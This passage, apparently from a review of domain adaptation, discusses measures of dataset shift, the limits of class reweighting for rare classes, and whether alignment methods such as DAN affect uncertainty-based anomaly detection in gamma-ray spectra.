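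Johansson and colleagues propose measuring only whether the source has enough examples wherever the target has any. Their measure can be zero even when the two datasets contain the same groups in different proportions, but a target group missing from the source still counts as a difference. The measure therefore seems better suited to anomalies.

Reweighting helps less. A class absent from the source has no defined weight, because computing it would mean dividing by zero. A class present but rare in the target gets only a weak guarantee. Tachet des Combes and colleagues give an upper bound on how far any class's features can differ between the datasets, but the bound is inversely proportional to the share of the rarest class. If that share is 1%, an overall target error of 1% is enough to make the bound meaningless, because a classifier can be right 99% of the time and still misclassify every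 member of that class.

A classifier's predictions of a rare class can become hard to use even when it recognises that class well. In the one-feature example, shifting the target by 0.4 makes the classifier miss almost none of the second, rare class. But only 26% of the inputs it assigns to that class belong there, down from 95% before the shift. Someone searching for the rare class would get nearly three false alarms for every correct result.

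These studies mostly judge alignment by classification accuracy, which is little guide to how well anomalies are detected. Lalor and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they tested whether a network's uncertainty could identify the spectra it had misclassified. With one of the transformer networks, DAN raised the AUROC from 0.902 to 0.940 on lanthanum bromide and left it almost unchanged on sodium iodide (0.921 and 0.923), so alignment didn't make uncertainty a worse indicator of errors. But the test used DAN, not Deep CORAL, and all the spectra came from isotopes in the training data. A direct test would leave an isotope out of the simulated source, include it in the measured target, and compare how well a detector finds it before and after alignment.
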